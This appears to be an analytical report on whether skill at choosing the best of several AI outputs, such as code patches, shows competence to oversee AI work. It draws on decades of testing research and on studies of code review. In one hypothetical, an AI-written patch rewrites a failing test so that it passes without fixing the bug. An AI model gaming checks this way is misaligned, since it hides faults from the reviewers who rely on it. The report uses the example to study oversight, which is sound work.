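# Does skill at picking the best output show competence to oversee AI-generated work?

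## What choosing, checking and doing each require

People often supervise AI systems by choosing among their outputs. A language model can produce several versions of a piece of work in minutes, and a person or a second model keeps the one that looks best. Taking responsibility for the work also requires rejecting every version when none is good enough, finding the fault in a version that looks fine, and saying what a correct one would contain. An employer might reasonably suppose that someone who keeps picking the best version can do these things too, but the question is whether skill at choosing is good evidence of that.

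Some programming tools already let users choose among several AI outputs. OpenAI's *Command line options*, a reference page for its coding tool Codex, lists a setting for one to four attempts at the same task. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has a command that gives one task to several models at once. Another AI agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks the agent to merge parts of several. Picking from a set is one way to speed up work that is limited by how fast a person can review code. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, described his own reviewing speed as the natural bottleneck on work with parallel coding agents, since even one model produces code faster than he can comfortably check it.

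### One bug, four patches

Suppose a booking site reminds customers of their appointments by email and by text message. Customers who book in winter for a date after the clocks go forward get their reminders an hour late. An engineer asks an AI tool for a fix and receives four patches, or sets of code changes. Patch A sends every email reminder an hour earlier in the summer months, which corrects the reminders for bookings made in winter but makes those for bookings made in summer an hour early. Patch B recalculates the clock time when each email goes out. Patch C does the same, but breaks the calendar export by changing a function that the export also uses. Patch D rewrites the test that exposed the bug so that it passes without the bug being fixed. None of the four patches fixes the text messages, which use a separate copy of the faulty calculation.

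Picking the best patch is selection, which means choosing the best item from a candidate pool that someone else supplies. The engineer should pick B, and she can work that out by looking at where the patches differ. She doesn't need a standard for what is good enough, because the pool always has a best member, even if every member is bad. Comparing the patches won't lead her to the text messages, because all four patches omit them and the omission gives her no reason to prefer one over another. This is a shared error, a fault that every candidate in the pool has.

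Whether to merge B, that is, make it part of the main version of the program, is an acceptance decision. Patches A, C and D no longer matter, and the engineer needs a standard to judge B against. Google divides its standard among three approvals, though one person often gives them all: another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the code agrees that it belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language checks its style. Google also encourages reviewers to approve a change that improves the code, even if it isn't perfect. To decide sensibly, any team needs to know that B leaves the text messages broken. Under Google's policy, B might go in with a note about them. A team that closes the bug report when it merges a patch would want them repaired first.

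Reviewers do a lot of work before they reach such a decision. Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, watched ten participants at a software company carry out 34 reviews while thinking aloud. The reviewers first worked out the context of the change and the reason for it. They then repeated a cycle of understanding a piece of code, assessing it and deciding whether to accept, reject, comment or look for more information. They voted on each change from −2 to +2, and a change needed a total of at least +2 to be accepted. These votes rated each change by itself and did not rank it against alternatives.

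The standard can also be much higher than an automatic check suggests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what code enters a software project, reviewed 296 patches to three open-source projects, written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers use to measure AI coding. METR does not read this as a limit on what the models could do, because the models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments.

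Finding B's faults is error detection, which means saying what is wrong and where. The engineer could correctly refuse B on a hunch without detecting any fault. METR asked its maintainers for the main reason behind each refusal, and the answers ranged from untidy code to damage elsewhere in the program to failure to fix the reported problem. In the booking example, the problem is in a file that B doesn't touch, so she could read every line of the patch carefully and miss it. To find it, she needs to know something the patch doesn't show. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers through 25 reviews and found that they often compared the change with both the solution they expected and the one they would have thought ideal. Only five of the 25 reviews ended in outright approval. Some reviews were shallow, however. One reviewer explained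 that he trusted the automated tests when a change was really big, which meant he could decide whether to accept it while doing very little error detection.

Writing a correct patch is production, which means making the work oneself without seeing any candidates. The engineer has to trace the cause, work out for herself that the fix is to compute the time at sending, find both places that need it and write code that runs. She does not have to follow someone else's reasoning, so she might write an excellent fix and still fail to notice that C, written by someone else, breaks the calendar export.

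In the rest of this report, oversight means selecting an output, deciding whether to accept it, and detecting and correcting its errors, all by someone answerable for the result. If an engineer picks B, merges it and hears in April from customers that their text messages came late, the engineer selected the better output but failed at oversight by merging it without catching the error.

### Where people and models only select

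Best-of-n sampling automates the choice among patches. A model generates n outputs for one prompt, a judge (a person or model that evaluates outputs) scores each one, and the procedure returns the output with the highest score. The judge is usually a reward model, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as a function that assigns a number to a prompt and response, with higher numbers for preferable responses to the same prompt. The number may represent human preference or, in mathematics and coding, correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, calls a reward model used this way a "reranker". It ranks finished outputs, and no step checks whether the top one is good enough to use.

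Researchers compare the result with a random pick and a perfect one, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) does with 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified problem. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used three patches for each of those problems, each from a different model. The average candidate solved 76.1% of the problems, the judge's selections solved 78.2%, and a perfect selector would have solved 84.4%. That last figure is the pool's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. The judge therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random pick. For the 15.6% of problems with no correct candidate, the procedure still returned a patch.

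Preference labelling puts a person, or sometimes a model, in the same position. The labeller sees two outputs for one prompt and says which is better, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and train a reward model to predict them. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), developers then use reward models wherever an estimate of human preferences is useful: ranking outputs to build training data, scoring a model's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by reward), and running best-of-n. The labeller only selects, and the label doesn't record how good either output is. A label that ranks B over D therefore has the same form as one that ranks one useless patch over another. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) changes the label to keep some of this information. Its simulated labeller, working on film reviews, chooses among the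 first text, the second text and an "outside option" whose score sits at the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so the labeller can reject both texts. This brings the task somewhat closer to an acceptance decision.

A model judge is a model that evaluates work in a person's place. Usually, a developer gives a language model the task, one or more candidates and some instructions or a checklist, and the model returns a score or a choice. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to pick patches with a judge, which are scoring each one separately and comparing them. Separate scoring takes fewer calls to the judge, but the judge must be calibrated on an absolute scale, so that a seven means the same thing for every patch. Comparison doesn't require this calibration. A well-calibrated scorer could also decide whether to accept a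 patch if someone set a pass mark, but plain best-of-n has no pass mark and uses the scores only to rank candidates.

### Terms from testing

Educational testing also distinguishes between selecting an answer and producing one. A multiple-choice question asks the test taker to pick from a few printed answers, while a constructed-response item asks them to supply their own. *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) arranges formats from multiple choice to live performance according to how tightly each constrains the response. In a chapter on scoring constructed responses by computer, Bennett draws the same line as the patch example, between generating a response and selecting one from a small set. According to R&D Connections' *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, multiple choice dominates large-scale testing because people can answer many questions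 in the time available, which covers more of the subject and leaves less to luck, and because machines can mark the answers. The same article adds that many of the skills schools teach are too complex for the format to measure well. Ordinary multiple-choice questions are also written to include a right answer, whereas the four patches in the engineer's case may all be wrong.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when every rise in one comes with a proportionate rise in the other, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For scores S and Q, it equals cov(S, Q) / (σ_S σ_Q), where cov(S, Q) is the covariance, a measure of how the two vary together around their averages, and σ_S and σ_Q are their standard deviations.

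*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes reliability as how consistent scores are when the tester repeats the measurement. One way to estimate it is to give the same people two versions of a test and correlate the results. METR's study offers a rough example from code review. Its maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, without being told where the patches came from, and accepted about 68% of them. Some of that disagreement may be due to the set-up, since the reviewers could not run the usual automatic tests and the bugs were old, but acceptance decisions by qualified people are still far from perfectly repeatable.

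Validity is harder to define. In the first half of the twentieth century many theorists equated it with correlation, and *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes J. P. Guilford's 1946 remark that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 2023) takes the later view from the American testing profession's 1999 *Standards*, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so a test that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. Research on best-of-n needs the older, narrower idea, in which judge validity, written ρ, is the correlation between a judge's scores and the true quality of the outputs.

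The same scores can be valid for ranking patches but not for deciding which to merge. Suppose the true quality of patches A to D is 3, 6, 4 and 1 out of 10, and merging requires 8. A judge that scores every patch three points too high gives them 6, 9, 7 and 4. Its scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with true quality, and it correctly picks B as the best patch, but it also wrongly approves B for merging. If the judge adds the same three points every time it scores the patches, its scores are also perfectly reliable; Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

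### The inference in three premises

Someone who reasons from good selection to competent oversight rarely spells out the steps. Set out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. People who select well can usually also produce.
2. People who can produce can oversee.
3. Both links still hold for someone whose only work is selecting.

If people who are good at picking the best AI output can usually produce such work themselves, and people who can produce it can usually oversee it, then it may seem that someone whose whole job is picking, and who does it well, is competent to oversee. This does not necessarily follow, because each premise allows exceptions. The good selectors who can produce the work might mostly be among the minority of producers who cannot oversee it. The argument does not apply in this form to a reward model, which returns a number and writes no patches, so its fitness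 to oversee would have to be shown in another way.

Evidence on whether people who choose good answers can also produce them comes mainly from tests that give the same people both multiple-choice and written questions. A high correlation between the two scores would only partly support the premise that they can, because it would show that people rank in much the same order on both, and a whole class could keep its order while failing the written test. Experiments that show individuals recognising an answer they could not have supplied test the premise more directly.

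To test whether being able to produce work helps people oversee it, the useful studies compare judges who can do a task with judges who cannot, and record what each group accepts and which faults it finds. Gonçalves and colleagues observed a habit of comparing a change with one's own solution, which suggests one way that being able to produce could help, but not how much. If people who cannot write a patch turned out to check patches well, the premise that people who can produce can oversee could still be true, but the argument would no longer need to show that someone can produce the work.

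Testing the premise about someone who only selects requires evidence collected over time. The people in most studies of testing and reviewing learned their subject at least partly by doing it, so any links between skills found in those studies may depend on that practice. An engineer who wrote patches for ten years and began choosing among AI-written ones last month still has that experience to draw on, unlike a colleague who joined after the change and has only ever chosen. How much of that skill the first engineer will keep after five years of choosing is an open question. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or check work after a tool has taken over doing it. A single test of how well people select today cannot distinguish the two engineers, so to detect deskilling, researchers have to measure people's unaided work before and after the tool arrives, or compare people who trained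 with the tool against people who trained without it.

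## How closely multiple-choice and written-answer scores agree

People who do well on multiple-choice tests usually also do well on written-answer tests of the same subject. Educational researchers have compared the two formats for decades, mostly by giving the same people both. Their results are the strongest evidence that people who are good at selecting answers can usually also produce them.

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions, with each set in three formats. In one format students wrote the answer, in another they picked it from a list, and in the third they crossed out every option they believed was wrong (a version of multiple choice named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs). Traub and Fisher then checked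 whether the formats measured the same ability, allowing for differences in noise and scale. They found no evidence of a difference in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension, written answers measured something different from both kinds of multiple choice. A sample of 199 might be too small to reveal a slight difference in mathematics, but it would probably have revealed a large one.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying abilities, or factors, could explain the correlations among a set of scores. If choosing and writing drew on separate abilities, a model with one factor for each format should fit the scores better than a model with a single factor. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, compared such models on the Advanced Placement Computer Science exam, which American secondary-school students take after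 a year-long course. The single-factor model fitted best in both of two random halves of the students. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, studied the same exam and the chemistry exam, and concluded that the written sections mostly measure the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. The computer science result is more relevant to an engineer choosing among patches, because students write code in the written section.

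### Correcting for unreliable scores

Factor models separate ability from random error. A plain correlation between two sets of scores does not, so it understates how closely the underlying abilities agree. Every score depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up or how strict the marker was, and this luck differs from one test to the other. Testers correct for it with the formula

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

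where r_true estimates what the correlation would be if neither test contained random error. Suppose a class's multiple-choice and written scores correlate at .72, and the tests have reliabilities of .85 and .75. The product of the reliabilities is about .64 and its square root about .80, so the corrected correlation is about .90.

The correction for unreliability can be large when tests are short. In *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007) analysed the answers of 3,918 Ohio pupils in grades 3 to 8 to a one-hour test that had both kinds of question. In fourth-grade mathematics, the reliability was .32 for the multiple-choice questions and .67 for the written ones. With reliabilities that low, the observed correlation would be only about .46 even if both sets of questions measured exactly the same ability.

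The formula also magnifies any mistake in the reliabilities. If the written test in the first example really had a reliability of .85, the corrected correlation would be .85 instead of .90. A corrected correlation close to 1 means the two abilities are hard to tell apart on those tests, but they could still be different.

### Results across many tests

The figure most favourable to the premise comes from Rodriguez's *Construct equivalence of multiple-choice and constructed-response items* (2003), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). According to Schult and Sparfeldt's *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (2016), Rodriguez found an average correlation close to 1 between multiple-choice and written-answer scores when both formats used the same question and differed only in whether the test printed options. Rodriguez's overall average, before correction,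 was .67.

In a newer meta-analysis, *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023) found the same uncorrected average correlation, .67. This estimate draws on 34 studies and has a plausible range of .57 to .76. It is probably somewhat low, because they removed correlations above .90 as outliers. Assuming reliabilities of .85 and .75, correcting for measurement error would raise .67 to .84. Unlike Rodriguez, they found no significant evidence that using the same question in both formats raised the correlation.

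Their averages also varied with the kind of test. Scores agreed more closely across formats in mathematics (.85) than in reading and writing (.64), which fits what Traub and Fisher had found in a single group of students. But the mathematics correlation fell from .93 on low-stakes tests to .53 on high-stakes tests. Short written answers correlated with multiple choice at .80, and essays at .46. Markers agree less about essays, so unreliability explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Even if reliability were just .50 for the essays and .85 for the multiple-choice tests, correcting for it would raise the essay correlation only to about .71. The lower correlation for essays matters for the premise because writing a patch or a report is more like writing an essay than filling in a word.

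Even when separate factors for the two formats fit better than a single one, the factors usually correlate strongly. Schult and Sparfeldt cite Lissitz, Hou and Slater (2012), who found correlations between .74 and .94. At .74, ability in one format accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the other.

A high correlation may not be enough to treat two tests as measures of one ability. As Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation*, frames the question, the scores should also relate to other things in similar ways. Schult and Sparfeldt checked this with two international tests of fourth-graders, PIRLS in reading and TIMSS in mathematics. They separated the multiple-choice questions from the written ones and compared each set with German pupils' school grades, using 7,581 pupils for reading and 5,111 for mathematics. In reading, the correlation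 with grades was .50 for multiple choice and .52 for written answers. In mathematics it was .55 and .53. (Both are really negative, since 1 is the best German grade.)

Multiple-choice and written-answer scores correlated at .62 in reading and .61 in mathematics, before correction. Schult and Sparfeldt also built pairs of mixed tests, each about half multiple choice and half written, and these correlated only slightly higher, at .67 in reading and .62 in mathematics. Most of the disagreement between the formats was therefore what one would expect between any two tests of that length. However, developers of such tests tend to drop questions that don't fit a single scale before the real test begins, which makes the formats look more alike than they might otherwise. For this reason, Schult and Sparfeldt treat the difference they found in reading as a minimum.

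Breuer and colleagues found larger differences in how scores from the two formats correlate with other measures. School performance correlated at .38 with multiple-choice scores and .27 with written scores. Motivation to achieve correlated more strongly with written scores (.39) than with multiple-choice scores (.17), although only five results went into that comparison. Perhaps writing an answer takes more persistence than choosing one.

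If both formats measure the same ability, multiple choice is often the more efficient way to measure it. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) studied the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and United States history and found that the written answers added little information to the multiple-choice scores. Information here is a measure of precision, equal to one divided by the square of the standard error, so halving the error quadruples the information. In the 1994 version, quoted by Schult and Sparfeldt, Lukhele and colleagues estimated that an essay would take about 20 times as much exam time as multiple choice to give the same information about an average student. The exams also let students choose which written questions to answer. Scoring students only on which questions they chose, without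 reading their answers, gave almost as much information as scoring the answers.

The factor of 20 does not hold in general. On a school science test that Schult and Sparfeldt describe, multiple choice gave at most about twice as much information per minute. In their own data, multiple choice was more precise for pupils near or somewhat above the average, while written questions were more precise for very strong and very weak pupils. This may be because the tests contained few very hard or very easy multiple-choice questions. These calculations also assume that both kinds of question measure a single ability, so they would leave out the benefit of any extra skill that only essays measure.

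### The same order at a lower level

Multiple-choice and written scores can correlate perfectly even if everyone does worse in writing. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, found almost exactly this with general knowledge. They asked 72 questions, such as what the capital of Sweden is, with four options, with no options, or with only a hint such as the first letter of the answer. In a study of 142 adults, average scores without options or hints were 1.31 to 1.49 standard deviations lower than with options, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high. They then gave another 300 people 24 questions in each format. After they allowed for random error, the correlation between multiple-choice and written scores reached 1, meaning that the people who knew most with options also knew most without them.

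The average gap in the meta-analysis by Breuer and colleagues was smaller, at 0.65 standard deviations in favour of multiple choice. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and half of the test takers reach the pass mark on multiple choice, a gap of that size means that only about 26% will reach the same mark in writing. With a gap of 1.4 standard deviations, as in the study by Goecke and colleagues, about 8% would. A high correlation between the formats doesn't mean that the gap is small. Across the 39 results for which Breuer and colleagues had both figures, the correlation was unrelated to the size of the gap (r = −.03). An employer who knows that selection and production correlate at .9 therefore doesn't know whether a good selector can produce work of an acceptable standard.

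Guessing explains some of the gap. Someone who knows nothing has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly and a 50% chance on a true–false question. Someone who knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest can expect to score 55%, because they will guess about a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly. Test writers can make guessing less effective by not revealing how many options are correct. With four options and any number correct, a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time. In the meta-analysis, the gap between formats was 1.51 standard deviations for true–false questions and 0.60 for questions with one correct answer among four or five, although the true–false figure rests on only five results.

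These odds assume that all the wrong options look equally plausible, but Goecke and colleagues point out that they hardly ever do. A person who can rule out two of four options has an even chance of being right without knowing the answer. That partial knowledge is real, but it isn't enough to write the answer. The same applies to choosing among AI outputs. An engineer who picks one of four patches at random will get the best one a quarter of the time. If she can rule out two obviously bad patches and guesses between the other two, she will get it half the time, even if she has no idea how to fix the bug.

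### How much people with the same score differ

Even a very high correlation (r) allows large differences between individuals. Suppose we measure selection and production in standard deviations from the average, and the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter around it. People with a selection score of s then have an average production score of r × s, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around that average. At r = .9 this standard deviation is √.19, or about 0.44, so people who select equally well still differ in production by almost half as much as the whole population does.

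A person who selects better than 84% of people is one standard deviation above average at selection. Our best estimate is that this person is 0.9 standard deviations above average at production, but 95% of such people fall between about the 52nd percentile at production, barely above average, and the 96th.

The uncertainty is greater in practice, because .9 is the correlation between abilities without measurement error, and an employer has only a test score. In the earlier example with reliabilities of .85 and .75, the observed multiple-choice score would correlate with true writing ability at .72/√.75, or about .83. The standard deviation of writing ability among people with the same multiple-choice score then rises to 0.56. For someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the multiple-choice test, the 95% range widens to run from the 40th to the 97th percentile.

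Correlations also shrink when the people being compared are alike. A school year contains strong and weak pupils, whereas a company's code reviewers have all passed the same hiring process. Suppose selection skill correlates at .9 with programming skill in a wide population, but varies half as much among the reviewers. The correlation among the reviewers would then be only about .72, because their programming skill would still scatter just as much around the level predicted from their selection skill (by 0.44 of the wide population's standard deviation). Selection scores could still separate good engineers from people who can't program, but they would be a much poorer guide to which of two good selectors is the better programmer.

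### Students who learned to do both

Most participants in these studies were school or university students, who had usually learned their subject by both writing and choosing answers. Hollingworth and colleagues note that their pupils would not have been surprised by both kinds of question, since the state's own tests mixed them. Bennett and colleagues offered two possible explanations for finding a single factor in computer science. Both kinds of question may draw on some of the same mental processes, and a year-long course may give students little opportunity to become much better at one than at the other.

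If the second explanation is right, the correlation reflects the course as much as the skills. Suppose that an hour of either choosing or writing adds one point to a student's selection score, but only an hour of writing adds a point to the production score. Three students practise for 20, 40 and 60 hours, and each spends half of the time on writing. Their selection scores are 20, 40 and 60 and their production scores are 10, 20 and 30, so the correlation is exactly 1. A fourth student spends all 60 hours choosing answers and also gets a selection score of 60. The other three students' results would predict a production score of 30, but this student's is 0.

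Real skills are unlikely to be so separate, and reading good answers probably teaches people something about writing them. But the example shows why classroom correlations cannot support the premise that the skills stay linked in someone who only selects. The correlations come from people who practiced both selecting and writing, and that shared practice could make the correlations high even if selecting alone did nothing to improve writing. They are therefore a poorer guide to an engineer who has only ever chosen among patches than to one who wrote them for years first. Schult and Sparfeldt note that students who prepare for a test that is all multiple choice may learn the material more superficially, which is one reason to expect that the kind of practice matters.

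## Where choosing and producing come apart

Some multiple-choice questions require a test taker to work out the answer before looking for it among the options. One question for the Advanced Placement Computer Science exam prints a short program and asks what it outputs, with 5, 4, 3, 0 and an error message as the options. These give a student almost no help, so she has to trace the program step by step. Bennett, Rock and colleagues (1989), in *The Relationship of Constrained Free-Response to Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Items*, judged that many of the exam's multiple-choice questions are like this, which would help explain why scores for choosing and writing agree so closely on it. Other questions have too many possible right answers for a student to produce one and expect to find it in the list. She has to check each option against the question, which Bennett and colleagues thought was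 arguably a different process from writing a program.

An engineer choosing among AI-written patches usually can't expect to write her own fix and find the same lines among them, because there are many ways to fix a bug. If a test lets people work out an answer before they choose it, a high correlation between choosing and producing on that test is therefore weak evidence about her.

### Thinking of explanations

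In the 1970s, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, wanted to measure scientific thinking with problems that have no single right answer. In *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, Frederiksen and Ward (1978) described one such test, Formulating Hypotheses, which they tried out on applicants to graduate school in psychology. Each question describes a study and its main result, and the applicant writes possible explanations. In one study, children's average IQ rose with birth weight, from 84.8 in the lightest group to 95.9 in the heaviest. An applicant might suggest that premature birth or poverty causes both low birth weight and slower development.

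Frederiksen and Ward scored the quality of the explanations separately from their number. The number of explanations an applicant gave was almost uncorrelated with average quality (.05) and somewhat more correlated with the quality of the applicant's best explanation (.31).

Applicants also marked the explanation they thought best, which shows how well they chose among their own ideas. Their average explanation scored 17.9 for quality, the one they marked scored 19.7, and their actual best scored 22.1. They therefore achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over picking at random. On two companion tests, which asked for solutions to problems of research method and for ways to measure psychological traits, the figures were 28% and 20%. The standard was a ranking by four researchers, which other psychologists might dispute, but these applicants had often written a better idea than the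 one they picked.

Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test*, compared writing hypotheses with choosing them. They gave 172 psychology students in their last year of college six questions to answer in writing, then eight machine-scorable questions in which the students responded to hypotheses provided for them. Even after correction for unreliability, the scores agreed too poorly for the two versions to count as interchangeable forms of one test. Agreement was lowest for the number of hypotheses.

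The students also took tests of eight mental abilities. Quality scores from both versions rose with reasoning, mental flexibility, knowledge of psychology and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American entrance test for graduate school. Only the number of hypotheses that students wrote themselves was related to divergent production, the ability to think of many different answers to an open question. So choosing hypotheses still drew on much of what makes someone a good judge of an explanation, but not on the ability to think of unlisted explanations. The engineer in the booking example needs that ability to wonder whether text messages have the same bug as emails, because none of the four patches mentions text messages.

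Bennett and Rock (1993), in *Generalizability, Validity, and Examinee Perceptions of a Computer-Delivered Formulating-Hypotheses Test*, tried a computer version on 192 graduate students, with a limit of either 7 or 15 words for each explanation. Two to four questions marked by one judge were enough for consistent scores, with reliability coefficients in the .80s. Because the scores were this consistent, random error can't explain why they were only weakly related to GRE scores. They were more strongly related to ideational fluency, which is how readily a person comes up with ideas. But the GRE differs from this test in subject matter as well as format, so the result is less direct evidence about choosing than the comparison by Carlson and colleagues.

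The number of ideas also seems to matter for research itself. When Frederiksen and Ward followed up their applicants after the first year of graduate school, those who had written more hypotheses and other ideas were more likely to report publishing papers, collaborating on research and building equipment. GRE scores predicted these accomplishments less well but predicted grades and similar evaluations better.

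A more recent study, *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other* (Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg, 2019), used the same scenarios in both formats. In it, 139 undergraduates answered nine multiple-choice questions and nine written ones on generating hypotheses, designing experiments and drawing conclusions. The two sets of scores correlated at only .28. Multiple-choice scores correlated at .33 with scores on the SAT reading test (part of an American college entrance exam), compared with .12 for written scores. But nine questions make a short test, and the .28 could be low mainly because of random error. Sternberg and colleagues put the reliability of their questions at .44, which is exactly what the usual formula gives if the two formats are treated as halves of a single test that correlate at .28, so that figure can't help separate a real difference in ability from error.

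One of their multiple-choice questions shows how much easier the options can make a task. A gardener gives one plot more water than another, sees taller plants there and concludes that the extra water caused the difference. Students must pick the most plausible alternative explanation from five options. Three of these are that the plants were all the same species, that he forgot to water them one day and that he used sparkling water. None of the three describes a difference between the plots, so a student can rule them out without thinking of any explanation herself.

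Skill at choosing and skill at producing can go together even on problems with many right answers. *Evaluating an Underdetermined Response Type for the Computerized SAT* (Bennett, Morley and colleagues, 1999) reports correlations from the mid-.80s to the mid-.90s between scores on mathematics problems of this kind and SAT mathematics scores. Mathematics may differ from hypothesis writing because a student can check a proposed answer against the conditions in the problem, whereas no calculation shows that a list of explanations is complete. In *Psychometric and Cognitive Functioning of an Underdetermined Computer-Based Response Type*, a study of similar questions for the GRE, problems were harder when they required more than one correct answer or required test takers to decide whether a solution existed. Deciding whether a solution exists resembles the task of a reviewer who has to consider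 that every candidate may be wrong.

### Debugging one fault or three

The test closest to oversight is a debugging task. Bennett and colleagues studied how students who took the computer science exam in 1988 did on it. The students received a finished program that ran but gave wrong results, and they corrected it on paper by deleting and inserting lines. The program was supposed to move every item in a list one place along and bring the last item to the front. One faulty version moves the items along first, which overwrites the original last item, and then copies the wrong item to the front. It turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 1, 2, 3 instead of 4, 1, 2, 3.

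Half of the students, chosen at random, got a program with one bug, and the other half got a program with three. Bennett and colleagues then estimated how closely debugging, answering multiple-choice questions and writing programs were related, after allowing for measurement error.

| Correlation between | One bug (314 students) | Three bugs (300 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and multiple choice | .89 | .68 |
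| Debugging and writing programs | .98 | .74 |
| Multiple choice and writing programs | .97 | .98 |

With one bug, a single factor was enough to explain all three kinds of score. With three bugs, a model that made debugging a separate factor fitted slightly better. That factor had a correlation of .71 with the rest of the exam, so they shared only about half of their variation. At face value, skill at writing programs predicts very well whether someone can fix one bug, but much less well whether they can fix several.

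The evidence for this contrast is thin. *Developing and Evaluating a Machine-Scorable, Constrained Constructed-Response Item* (Braun, Bennett and colleagues, 1989), a companion report on the same students, gives the correlations before any adjustment. Debugging scores correlated with multiple-choice scores at .51 in the one-bug group and .47 in the three-bug group, and two random groups of about 300 students would often differ by that much by chance. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. One adjustment required the reliability of the debugging score. Bennett and colleagues could not measure this because their analysis included only one debugging problem per student, so they used the reliability of the programming questions instead. A single factor also fitted the three-bug group well by most of their measures.

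Even if the gap is real, the number of bugs may not have caused it. Bennett and colleagues suggest that students had less time for each bug in the three-bug program, so their scores on it may have depended more on speed. The order of the programs may also have mattered. Each student debugged two different programs in one class period, always starting with the one that had a single bug.

Results from the other program, which calculated rainfall statistics, also make it less likely that debugging is a separate skill. Scores on that program correlated with multiple choice at .35 when it had one bug and .29 when it had three, so the choice of program made more difference than the number of bugs. The same students' scores on the two debugging problems correlated at only .29 in one half of the sample and .26 in the other. If debugging were a separate skill, one would expect the two debugging scores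 to correlate more strongly with each other than either did with multiple choice, but scores on the list program correlated more strongly with multiple choice.

The study has stronger evidence for a link between writing programs and repairing a single bug than for that link disappearing at three bugs. Even the one-bug task left out a large part of oversight. The instructions told students that the program contained one to three bugs, all in certain widely spaced lines, so they didn't have to decide whether it was already correct. The engineer reviewing patch B isn't told that there is a bug or where to look, and the bug she needs to find is in a file that the patch doesn't touch.

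### Finding errors in writing

Tests of writing ability have also asked people to find a mistake in a sentence, choose a better wording or repair a faulty paragraph instead of writing something themselves. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, compared essays, objective questions and paragraph revision, and found no sign that any of them measured anything beyond general verbal ability. An ordinary verbal test measured writing ability better than any of the three. Cooper (1984), in *The Assessment of Writing Ability*, reviewed the research and concluded that scores on multiple-choice and essay tests of writing were closely related.

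Both results support the view that people who can recognise good writing can usually produce it. But essay scores are a poor standard. Cooper found that they were typically far less reliable than multiple-choice scores and could vary with how fast candidates wrote under time pressure, or even with their handwriting. If composing an essay takes some separate skill, such noisy scores could easily obscure it. Cooper also found that multiple-choice scores tended to overpredict how well minority candidates wrote essays, so the same multiple-choice score did not indicate the same level of writing in every group. The best measures of writing ability included both formats.

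The kind of error probably matters too. A careful reader can find a wrong verb ending in the sentence where it occurs, without planning an essay. But if an essay leaves out the strongest objection to its argument, no sentence contains the fault, and a reader will notice it only if they know the subject well enough to expect the objection.

### Clues in the answer options

Answer options can also help people who would otherwise get a question wrong. In *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent … SAT®-Mathematics Items*, Katz, Friedman and colleagues (1996) recorded 55 secondary-school students thinking aloud as they worked on SAT word problems. Each student attempted ten problems with options and ten without, matched in structure but with different stories and numbers. Students solved an average of 7.6 problems with options and 7.0 without, but the differences on individual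 problems were large.

Multiple-choice options help students partly by leaving out their wrong answers. A student who gets 36 when the options are 20, 30, 40 and 50 knows she has made a mistake and can try again. Among students who did the written problems first, Katz and colleagues found 43 wrong answers, not counting blanks. Of these, 22 were not among the options in the multiple-choice version, so the options would have alerted those students to their errors. Students may also have learned from this feedback. Those who did the multiple-choice problems first went on to solve 7.5 of the ten written problems, compared with 6.5 for those who started with the written ones.

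Options also make rough estimates more useful. One problem came with a figure, and many students judged the answer by eye. Students who had options needed only to get close enough to pick the nearest one. On the three problems with the largest gaps between formats, estimation and other informal methods succeeded 53% of the time with options and 19% without. Estimation is less useful when the options are close together.

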